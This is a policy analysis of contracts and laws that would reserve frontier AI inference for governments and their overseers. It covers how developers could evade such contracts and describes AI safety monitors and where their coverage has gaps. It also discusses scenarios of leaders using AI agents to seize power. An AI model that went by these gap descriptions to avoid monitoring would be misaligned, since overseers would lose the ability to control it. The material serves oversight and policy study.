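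Even a facility that expands regularly can lose share if developers grow faster. The UK's plan to grow twentyfold in five years means growth of about 1.8 times a year. The table shows how much of its initial share a facility would keep, including a case in which developers' growth slows to a doubling each year.

| Public facility | Developers' yearly growth | Kept after two years | Kept after five years |
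|---|---|---|---|
| Never expands | Fourfold | 6% | 0.1% |
| Twentyfold in five years | Fourfold | 21% | 2% |
| Never expands | Twofold | 25% | 3% |
| Twentyfold in five years | Twofold | 83% | 63% |

Fourfold annual growth may not last five years, because it would multiply a developer's computing by about a thousand. If it lasted two more years, a facility with 25,000 H100-equivalents would need 400,000 to keep its share. At \$30,000 each, the additional chips would cost about \$11 billion, though newer chips would provide the same computing for less. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who need computing are already outpacing public investment.

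The loss of share matters most when a government wants to check a developer's research as it happens. If a facility with fixed computing capacity could check 10% of that research when it opened, it could check only about 0.6% two years later, assuming the research grew as fast as the developer's computing.

The comparison with OpenAI's chip count matters much less for a job of fixed size. The auditor in the earlier example needed nearly four months to run a thousand tasks of a billion tokens each. At DeepSeek's rate, all of Isambard-AI could run them in about two days, however many chips OpenAI had by then.

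## Guarantees that pair a model with capacity

A public machine gives a government chips but no closed model to run on them, and a priority order may not reach the models a developer keeps for itself. A capacity guarantee would address both problems with one contract that binds a developer to supply a stated model together with a stated amount of inference.

The US government's recent arrangements with developers mainly concern early access to models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The June executive order's voluntary early-access arrangement depends on a framework that the White House had not published by 9 September, when advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition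 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The letter calls what the government gets "priority access". Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether this means only that officials see a model first or also that their requests go ahead of other customers'.

The proposals that come closest to a guarantee would give developers energy or permits in exchange for promises. They do not specify how much inference governments would get either.

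### What the contract has to fix

If a guarantee left out any of the terms below, the guarantor could easily keep it without giving the government much. The figures are illustrative, and the amount is the 2,000 agents used in the earlier examples.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Any model that the developer's own research agents use, under whatever name |
| Start | 14 days after that internal use begins |
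| Amount | 100,000 output tokens per second, with up to four times as much input |
| Response time | At least 50 tokens per second for each agent, measured every hour |
| Permitted uses | Defending public networks and checking the developer's research |
| Duration | Three years, including all successor models |
| Price | The lowest price any customer pays for a similar amount |
| Remedy | The developer's own agents stop using the model until it makes up the shortfall |

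The start date matters because developers use their models before they sell them. OpenAI had Astra in its research systems by 7 August 2026 and announced it on 3 September, at first for selected organisations. If the start date were the announcement and agencies then waited another 23 days, as they did for GPT-5.6, they would be at least 50 days behind OpenAI's researchers. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, that delay would be equivalent to losing about a fifth of the model's time horizon on hacking tasks. Mink adds in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the developer's staff spend the head start learning how to assign work to the new model and when to step in. They keep that experience after everyone else gets access.

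The guaranteed amount has to cover input as well as output. DeepSeek's customers sent 3.6 tokens for every one they received, so a developer that guaranteed only output could still throttle an agency by limiting how much its AI agents read. At the \$10 per million tokens assumed earlier, constant use of 100,000 output tokens per second would cost about \$32 million a year.

Yearly averages are a poor way to measure the service. A developer that promises 99% availability over a year could still shut the service down for almost 88 hours in a row, even during a cyberattack.

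The contract should list the permitted uses, which protects both sides. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an agency that wants tokens for water utilities has no reason to leave those questions open. The contract should also cover successor models automatically, because models can be succeeded quickly. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after it announced GPT-6 Astra.

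Refunds would be a weak remedy. Suppose the developer falls 40,000 tokens per second short for a whole day. At \$10 per million tokens, it would owe the agency about \$35,000, and a developer that needed the chips for its own research would readily pay that. A rule that stops the developer's own agents until it has made up the shortfall would take away something it values more than the money, and would work faster than a lawsuit.

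The contract then has to specify which failures are excusable. The export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models at once, and no company will accept a penalty for obeying the law. Disruptions from safety checks are harder to handle. Mink reports that OpenAI's checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, so a developer short of chips could blame the disruption on safety checks. One solution is to excuse a safety pause only if the developer applies the same pause to its own use of the model.

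### A fixed amount or a share

The contract can promise a fixed amount of inference, or a percentage of what the developer uses internally. If $I$ is the developer's internal inference, $F$ the fixed amount and $s$ the promised percentage, the two promises compare as follows:

$$\text{fixed amount as a share of internal use} = \frac{F}{I} \qquad\qquad \text{amount under a share} = sI$$

| Developer's internal use | Fixed 10 units, as a share of internal use | Amount under a 10% share |
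|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10% | 10 units |
| 400 units | 2.5% | 40 units |
| 40 units | 25% | 4 units |

The middle row shows the usual argument for guaranteeing a share instead of a fixed amount. When the developer's internal use quadruples, the fixed amount falls to 2.5% of it, while the 10% share grows to 40 units. A government needs that growth if it wants to check the developer's research, because there is four times as much to check, but not if it wants to defend a fixed number of networks. For that defense, even the fixed amount becomes more useful over time, since GPT-6.2 Astra did the Zero Energy job at less than half its predecessor's cost.

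The last row is a less familiar problem. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A share tied to internal use would have shrunk during the pause, just when officials had the strongest reason to test the model. The contract can avoid this by giving the government whichever amount is larger:

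$$G = \max(F,\ sI)$$

A share also makes the government's bill unpredictable. Under the minimum estimate for OpenAI's research agents in August, assuming 1,000 researchers, a 10% share would have cost about \$34 million a year. If internal use tripled every three months for a year, the same share would cost \$2.8 billion a year. Few legislatures would approve such an open-ended commitment, so the government should have the right to buy its share without being obliged to. It would need to tell the developer, perhaps every quarter, how much it intended to use, so that the developer could sell the rest.

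### How a developer could shrink a share

A share gives the developer a reason to report less internal use. The same agent can count as doing research, training, evaluation or customer service, depending on how the company labels the job. Suppose a developer's agents really use 400 units on its own research, so that a 10% share would be 40 units. The company could report the 400 units like this:

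| Label | Units | How the work gets the label | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | 100 | Correctly | – |
| Training | 150 | Agents do research tasks inside a training system | Staff use the agents' code, or no model learns from the results |
| Evaluation | 100 | The "test" is a list of the company's current bugs | Nobody records a score, and each test runs only once |
| Customer service | 50 | A related company buys the tokens and hands back the work | The developer owns or pays the customer |

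The government would then get 10 units, 2.5% of the true total, which is no better than the fixed amount.

Some of this relabelling would be honest. An agent can fix a real bug, and the company can then train its next model on the record of the agent's work, so both labels are true. The contract needs a rule for such cases. It could count a job as internal use whenever anyone at the company uses the output for something other than training or testing a model.

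An auditor who added up the chip-hours under every label and compared them with cloud bills and electricity use could find hidden chips but not wrong labels. Under the earlier division of OpenAI's 2026 budget, agents' inference came to at most \$1.4 billion, and experiments and other research came to over \$21 billion. If the company relabeled three-quarters of the agents' inference as research, the research category would grow by about 5%. An outsider who saw only the total for each category would probably attribute this to normal variation.

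The auditor would therefore have to open individual jobs. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if one job in ten is mislabelled, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. If one in a hundred is mislabelled, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. Large jobs should have a higher chance of selection, because a few of them may account for most of the tokens.

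These inspections should be easier than auditing human researchers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems, unlike people, leave extensive logs and written reasoning. The metric they propose for internal inference would be the basis for calculating the share in the contract.

Auditors may be able to use OpenAI's monitoring to count tokens without relying on labels. Since August, detectors have inspected every token that the monitored models generate, in training and evaluation as well as in ordinary use. But the rules OpenAI described apply to work with tools, and for models below Astra's level they cover only reinforcement learning and evaluations. The count could therefore miss an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol to write research code.

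A government could also make most relabelling pointless by taking a smaller percentage of a wider total. Suppose the developer uses another 1,600 units for genuine training and evaluation, so that everything except sales to unrelated customers comes to 2,000. A 2% share of that is 40 units, whether the company calls a job research, training or a test. The government's capacity would then rise and fall with the developer's training schedule, which may have nothing to do with how many research agents it runs, but that seems a smaller problem than arguing about the purpose of thousands of jobs. Auditors would still have to check whether any customers were related to the developer.

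### Whether monitoring counts towards the amount

Monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour also uses inference. In August, OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% as much as the inference being monitored. Detectors that need little computing first check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing to read the agent's actions and reasoning.

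If monitoring counts towards a promise of 100,000 tokens per second, the agency's usable amount $x$ is given by:

$$x + 0.2x = 100{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 83{,}300$$

If monitoring counts against the guaranteed capacity, the government could run about 1,670 agents instead of the 2,000 it expected. If monitoring doesn't count, the developer has to find enough computing capacity for 120,000 tokens per second.

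The contract should promise tokens the agency can use, and the developer should supply the compute for monitoring in addition. If monitoring counted against the promised tokens, a developer could cut the government's capacity by adding checks, and an agency would have a reason to argue for fewer. The developer can include the cost of monitoring in its price.

A guarantee set as a share of the developer's compute should count monitoring the same way for both sides. If a developer's agents use 400 units and their monitors use 80, a 10% share gives the government 40 usable units when monitoring is counted for both sides or for neither. If the developer leaves out its own monitoring but counts the government's against the share, the government gets about 33 usable units, or 8.3% of what the developer's agents have.

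The compute overhead of monitoring government work may differ from OpenAI's 20% estimate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the estimate reflects OpenAI's internal research. OpenAI found that the overhead varied greatly between types of training and evaluation. Agents that answer letters should rarely trigger the compute-intensive investigators. Agents that search for security flaws behave much like attackers and could trigger them constantly, so the overhead may be highest for the work that governments most want to do.

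False alarms could also interrupt that work. Within OpenAI, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes of the most serious type of alert. An agency using agents to fight off an intruder would want a way to confirm in advance that the activity was authorised. Intelligence agencies would object to letting a company's systems read their agents' reasoning at all. They could run the monitors on their own chips, but would then have to supply the extra 20% themselves.

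### Data centres in exchange for access

Governments have things that developers want, particularly electricity, land and permits. Leicht proposes that US allies trade them for access. An ally would offer subsidised energy, or simply a power supply, to American companies that build data centres on its territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts to always provide frontier capabilities. If they broke the contract, the ally would cut off the power, making the data centre unusable.

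We can estimate what such a promise is worth to the company from a 2025 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The report, the third part of the series *Compute in America*, puts the cost of an H100 data centre at \$45,000 per chip, or \$11,250 a year over four years. Electricity accounts for only 5% of that, so even free electricity would save the company about \$560 per chip each year. At \$2 per chip-hour, that pays for 280 hours, so a country that covered the entire power bill would have paid for about 3% of the data centre's capacity.

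Getting a power supply is worth much more to a company than getting free electricity. IFP reports that a new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A chip that rents for \$2 an hour brings in \$17,520 a year and, on IFP's figures, costs about \$11,800 a year. Each year without power therefore costs the company roughly \$5,700 per chip in lost profit, ten times what a year of free electricity would save. The estimate combines a 2024 building cost with a 2026 rental price, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the figures were considerably wrong. A country with spare power that it can connect quickly has more to bargain with than one that offers only a discount.

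On IFP's figures, a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost \$4.5 billion, and leaving it idle would waste about \$1.1 billion a year. Leicht's penalty would be severe if the chips stayed there, but the company could ship them elsewhere and lose mainly the building. The penalty could also fall on the wrong company, because a cloud company often owns the data centre while the promise concerns a developer's model, so both would have to sign. A host that cuts the power also loses whatever inference it was still getting, so it might hesitate to do so over a minor breach. A right to take over more of the chips after each breach would be easier to use.

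The US government could also order a company to cut off foreign customers. Leicht expects technology companies to lobby hard against such an order to protect their investments abroad. The export controls on Mythos 5 took effect immediately, so lobbying could not have prevented the initial loss of access, although it might shorten a future loss.

The proposal mainly lacks a quantity. A company could keep a promise to "always provide frontier capabilities" by giving a whole country one slow account. The simplest quantity would be a share of the data centre. In the 100,000-chip example, 3% is 3,000 chips, enough for about 64,000 agents at DeepSeek's rate. The host could check the promise by counting chips and metering their power, without knowing anything about the developer's research. Because the share would be tied to that data centre, it would not grow when the developer expanded somewhere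 else.

The model's weights would have to be on site too, and Leicht warns that developers will not risk putting them in poorly protected data centres. He advises countries that want access to improve their security first.

### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposes Special Compute Zones, areas where US federal agencies would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, the companies would commit to protecting their models from foreign spies.

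IFP argues that companies spend too little on security because any company that spent enough alone would fall behind its rivals. If every company has to improve its security to get power and permits, none is at a disadvantage. The same reasoning applies to capacity. A developer that reserves tokens for the government while its rivals don't will have less left for research, but a condition on every zone would affect all the developers that build there.

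The commitments in IFP's summary cover security but not inference for the government. At OpenAI's 917,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, just 1% of a 5-gigawatt cluster would give the government about 46,000, nearly twice the size of Equinox. This would cost about \$800 million a year at \$2 per chip-hour, unless the government demanded the capacity for free as a condition of the permits.

The government has the most leverage before it grants a permit, but the capacity arrives years later, when no official would want to shut down a finished power station because the developer had not delivered the tokens it owed. The government could grant permits in stages and make each new stage depend on delivery from the last. It could not ask for too much, because a developer that disliked the terms could build in the Gulf states instead. IFP notes that these states also offer cheap energy, along with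 money from sovereign wealth funds.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's waiting period

The two most prominent American plans of late 2026 for controlling frontier developers do not mention government capacity among their main terms. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal controls on models, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

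The signatories could most easily add an amount of inference to the Accord as a condition of the audits. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and one standard could be the number of tokens an auditor gets for each new model. But that capacity would still go to auditors whom the companies hire. To provide capacity for the government, the Accord would have to name an agency, the models it may use, the amount of inference it gets and a remedy if it doesn't receive that amount. The Accord would also need legal force, since President Trump described it only as morally binding.

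In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is about government capacity, but provisions for it could fit under two of them.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. Anthropic's promise, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research on making future models more capable. Anthropic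 could still use the new model for safety research or sell it to customers, so the wait would not free chips for the government. After its own restrictions in August, OpenAI moved most of the affected chips to other models within a week.

A law could add the missing half by requiring the developer to supply the model to government testers from the first day of the wait, with enough inference to finish their work by the last. For the earlier auditor with a thousand tasks of a billion tokens each, that would mean:

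| Length of the wait | Tokens per second needed | Chips at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 827,000 | 770 |
| 60 days | 193,000 | 180 |
| 90 days | 129,000 | 120 |

The total is a trillion tokens in every case, which costs \$10 million at \$10 per million tokens. A longer wait lets the government use fewer chips, and a short wait does little for testers who have only 100,000 tokens per second. The law would also have to define when the wait begins. Anthropic's wait begins when it finishes training a model. Under that rule, a developer could delay the start by continuing to train a model slightly while its researchers already used it. Starting the government's access at the first internal use would prevent this.

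Starting with the evaluators would be cheaper. Amodei wants them to have the same kind of access as employees, which could include an employee's supply of inference. If a law gave ten government evaluators the \$7,000 of tokens a day that OpenAI reported for its 90th-percentile researcher in August, their combined allowance would be about \$26 million a year. If the law instead tied the allowance to the 90th-percentile researcher's use, it would rise whenever that use rose.

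## The case against reserving capacity for governments

Reserved chips, public machines and capacity guarantees would give officials more frontier inference. In most examples so far, officials used it to check developers or defend public networks. Opponents argue that the same agents would work just as well for a president who wanted to stay in power. They also object that in a shortage, chips set aside for officials are taken from other users, and officials may get to choose which users lose them.

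### What a head of state could do with more capacity

Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, along with military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A head of state may be able to demand a developer's best model on grounds of national security, and the company's employees would struggle to prevent this. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier development under a single agency. The leader uses its AI workforce to win elections, watch the population and bring selective legal cases against opponents. The same systems then carry out a cyberattack, which the leader blames on another country to justify taking emergency powers.

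That scenario depends on superhuman skill at political strategy, but a leader could do a lot of damage with less. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, and a leader could then enforce the law mainly against political opponents.

The quantity of inference matters a great deal for this purpose. The 2,000 agents in the earlier examples produce 100,000 tokens per second, or 8.64 billion a day. If examining one person's tax and business records takes 100,000 output tokens, the agents could examine 86,400 people a day, or about 31 million a year. A 2026 model could probably do much of this work.

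Human officials also restrain a leader because they can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. In another Forethought scenario, a popular president replaces staff throughout the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president continue. Replacing so many people would take a large and dependable supply of inference, which a reservation provides.

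If displacement rights let a president claim extra chips by declaring a national emergency, they would give the president a reason to declare one. The agreement would then provide the government with its largest supply of agents while the president was claiming the most power.

### Who loses in a shortage

Many customers already get less inference than they want. Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the consultancy Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these companies had used up their plans' allowances and could perhaps have paid for more. But new supply is uncertain, because up to \$44.6 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts depend on financing that one supplier, Nscale, had yet to find.

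A developer that had to free chips for the government would choose which of its other uses to cut. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a model of that choice. A developer divides its computing among research on more capable models ($x$), safety research ($s$) and customers ($i$):

$$x + s + i = 1$$

The shares start at 50%, 5% and 45%. They apply over 18 months, in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. A regulator who wants more safety research must decide whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Customers lose either way, because slower capability research delays better models.

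In its stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, and described itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan also infers from this that Anthropic values using a unit of compute for research more than the revenue it would earn by selling that unit to customers. This inference rests on the filing and not on Gan's model, in which the developer has no aims of its own.

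Anthropic's accounts fit that reading. *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had \$11.6 billion of revenue and spent \$5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Gan calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. If that share held for the quarter, Anthropic earned about \$7.70 or more for every dollar it spent on compute for those customers, yet it spent most of its compute budget on other uses, including serving free users. The \$7.70 is an average, and additional tokens might have sold for less.

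If Gan is right, a reservation at ordinary prices would probably displace customers more than research. While a developer has customers waiting at a fixed price, it loses about the same revenue for each chip it takes from customers. Each further cut to research does more harm, because the developer gives up its least promising experiments first. OpenAI's behaviour in August also suggests this, since it moved most of its restricted chips to other research. If a government reserved 1% of Anthropic's compute and the company took it all from paying customers, the supply to those customers would fall by at least 3.7%.

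Gan's model does not include a government reservation, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the harm one would do. The table starts after the regulator has raised safety research to 14.8% of compute by reducing customers' share. The chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans permanently lose control of AI, is then 57.7%. The table assumes that the government takes 1% of all compute and uses it for work that does not affect that risk.

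| Where the 1% comes from | Services that customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 57.7% |
| Capability research | 1.2–2.1% | 57.3% |
| Safety research | None | 59.0% |

The losses are percentages of what customers would have received over the 18 months at the original shares. The figure for capability research is a range because it depends on whether its chips can serve customers once the research is finished. The risk figures are high because Gan starts from another group's assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the differences between rows matter more than the figures themselves.

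Safety research is the worst place to take chips from for a government reserve, but a developer may be tempted to cut it because it brings in little revenue. Outsiders might not notice a cut. Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6% of its research compute covers a single week and relies on approximate labels.

A contract could require the developer to take the government's share from capability research. Gan finds that capability research becomes the better source of extra safety compute when it uses more than about 64% of the total, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic may have passed that level in 2026. The case for a reservation is weaker if it adds nothing to safety research, because the government's use of the tokens would then have to justify the delay.

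Companies that defend their own networks could lose capacity when they most need it. A government would invoke a displacement right during a serious cyberattack, when hospitals, banks and security firms would also want more agents. If the government took chips from a hospital already fighting off the attackers, the public would gain only if officials used them better than the hospital had.

The loss could also fall on the wrong company. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and compete with it, and that Anthropic warned investors these suppliers might put their own needs first. If the government claimed chips from one of them, that supplier could take them from Anthropic rather than from its own AI products.

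*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June export controls showed that allies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It expects such restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A reservation would slow allies' service without ending it, but would give them a similar reason to seek alternatives.

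How much this matters depends on the size of the reservation. The 1,000 chips in the earlier cyberattack example are less than 0.1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and few customers would notice if they were reserved. Reserving 10% of a developer's compute would displace many people.

### Officials' leverage over companies

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, soon after the administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* collected the objections that followed. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the United States was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S.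 AI market". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

Opinions were mixed. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called the government's involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Anthropic itself had asked for stronger safeguards as models improved.

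These people objected to control over releases, but control over capacity could give officials more room for favouritism. Few outsiders would know how the government had divided an order for chips, whereas everyone can see when it holds back a model. Suppose officials need 10,000 chips for two weeks. They could take 2,000 from each of five developers, or all 10,000 from a company that had criticised the president and was halfway through a training run. They could defend the second choice by saying that those chips suited the work.

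RUSI argues that without shared standards for access, each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Companies on good terms with the government have reason to please officials even without threats, because early cooperation may bring them contracts and keep competitors out.

Courts can restrain officials, but slowly. The Defense Department applied a supply-chain label to Anthropic early in 2026. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a page of investment research. A company that waits months for a judgment may fall a model generation behind its competitors.

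Fixed rules would leave officials less discretion. A law could require every developer above a published size to provide the same percentage of its compute at a published price, and require the government to report each order afterwards. RUSI contrasts American practice with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when officials may demand access to a model. The June executive order relies on a classified threshold. Equal percentages would still affect companies differently, since a company with idle chips would lose less than one turning customers away.

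### Safeguards against the executive

Supporters of reserved capacity propose dividing it among several public bodies, logging its use, limiting its purposes by law and returning unneeded capacity to the market. A hostile executive could use its control of the budget and security clearances to attack each safeguard.

Suppose the executive, the legislature, the courts and independent testers each receive 500 of the 2,000 agents. If checking work takes a tenth of the inference used to produce it, as in the earlier example, the legislature's 500 agents could check the output of 5,000 agents, so the overseers would need fewer agents than the executive.

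The executive can also buy inference outside the reserve. If the executive had 20,000 agents in total, the legislature could check a quarter of their work, and the three other bodies together could check three-quarters, so the law would have to set the overseers' share as a percentage of the executive's total use. Forethought recommends giving information to members of all the major parties. They should all have access to the agents too, because the president's party may control the legislature.

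In the United States, Congress can fund tokens for itself and the courts through their own budgets, preferably several years in advance. An executive agency can more easily cut off testers who depend on its grants. Security clearances are a harder problem because, although members of Congress and federal judges do not need them, their staff do, and executive agencies decide who gets them. A president could leave Congress with 500 agents but no staff cleared to use them on classified work. Overseers could still examine most civilian agencies on unclassified networks.

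Forethought proposes that developers record how people use their models, along with each user's role and duties, and look for patterns of misuse. This would work well against the selective enforcement described earlier, because a leader who used AI to examine millions of people would leave a record each time. It is a poor defence against a single cyberattack, which could be over before anyone read the log. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

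An executive branch that holds the only copy of the logs can classify them, delay their release or delete them. The developer could send a second copy to a court as the agents work, so that nobody could later alter the record unnoticed. Intelligence agencies would resist this, and on an isolated network they could prevent it.

A law and a contract could both forbid partisan use of reserved capacity. Forethought values contracts because a government cannot change their terms on its own, particularly if the developer enforces them technically. But NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable military AI, which makes such enforcement harder. A sealed copy of a model on a government machine would protect an agency in a dispute like the one over Mythos, but the developer would be unable to intervene if a president ignored the contract.

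The law should also limit emergency claims. It could end the government's right to displace other users after seven days unless the legislature voted to extend it. It could also increase the overseers' capacity in proportion whenever the executive increased its own. These rules would not stop a leader from ignoring the legislature, but they would make it obvious that the leader was doing so.

An agency that reserves 1,000 chips and uses them 20% of the time leaves 800 idle on average. If the supplier could sell the idle time to customers who accepted interruptions, the reservation would displace far fewer other users. This would not prevent abuse, and an agency could run pointless work on its chips to keep them. Charging the agency less for the hours it returned would discourage that.

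The legislature's unused capacity should go to the market too, and never to the executive. Otherwise a president could gain AI agents by delaying the security clearances of the legislative staff who were supposed to use them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many such protections. It still expects them to help, because some leaders would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. A leader who first has to stop payments, revoke clearances and take control of logs also gives opponents some warning.

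Even if no capacity were reserved for any public body, the executive could still use frontier AI, because the Defense Department already dominates federal AI contracts and can buy tokens like any other customer. The legislature, the courts and independent testers would be most likely to run short of compute. The opponents' argument is therefore much stronger against reserving capacity that the executive controls than against reserving capacity for the bodies that oversee it.

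### Limiting developers' internal use instead

A government could also narrow the gap by restricting how much inference developers use for their own research. If a developer had to cut its research agents from 198,000 to 19,800, a government with 2,000 agents would go from having about one for every hundred of the developer's to one for every ten, without buying any chips. The president would gain no agents, and the developer could sell the inference it no longer used.

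Developers would resist such a limit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong reasons to use their most capable systems internally, especially for work too valuable or too risky to offer to outsiders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". A limit on internal agents would make that goal harder to reach.

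It might slow research less than the numbers suggest. In Gan's model, the pace of research at a given level of AI ability depends on compute as follows:

$$\text{pace} \propto \sqrt{\text{research share} \times \text{total compute}}$$

If the pace of research scales with the square root of the compute used for it, halving research's share of compute cuts the pace to about 71%. Growth in the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, shortens the resulting delay, so the developer reaches the final level of ability after 22.1 months instead of 18. The square root is an assumption, and real research might respond more or less strongly to compute.

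The limit would have to cover all of a developer's capability research. If it covered only research on the newest model, the developer could move the chips to research on older ones, as OpenAI did in August. A developer could also avoid much of the limit by relabelling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals Gan describes, would make relabelling harder by requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can examine.

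This policy would give officials leverage too, because they could exempt companies they liked. Sacks's objection about falling behind China would also apply, since an American limit would not bind Chinese developers.

Even with a limit on a developer's internal use, the government would also still need inference compute of its own to look for flaws in public networks, or to test whether a model was as safe as its developer claimed. It would also have to rely on the developer's records to know whether the developer was obeying the limit.

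A government could combine a limit with a small reservation for auditors. At the earlier rate of one auditing agent for every ten research agents, checking the work of 19,800 research agents would take 1,980 auditing agents, which a government with 2,000 agents could just manage.
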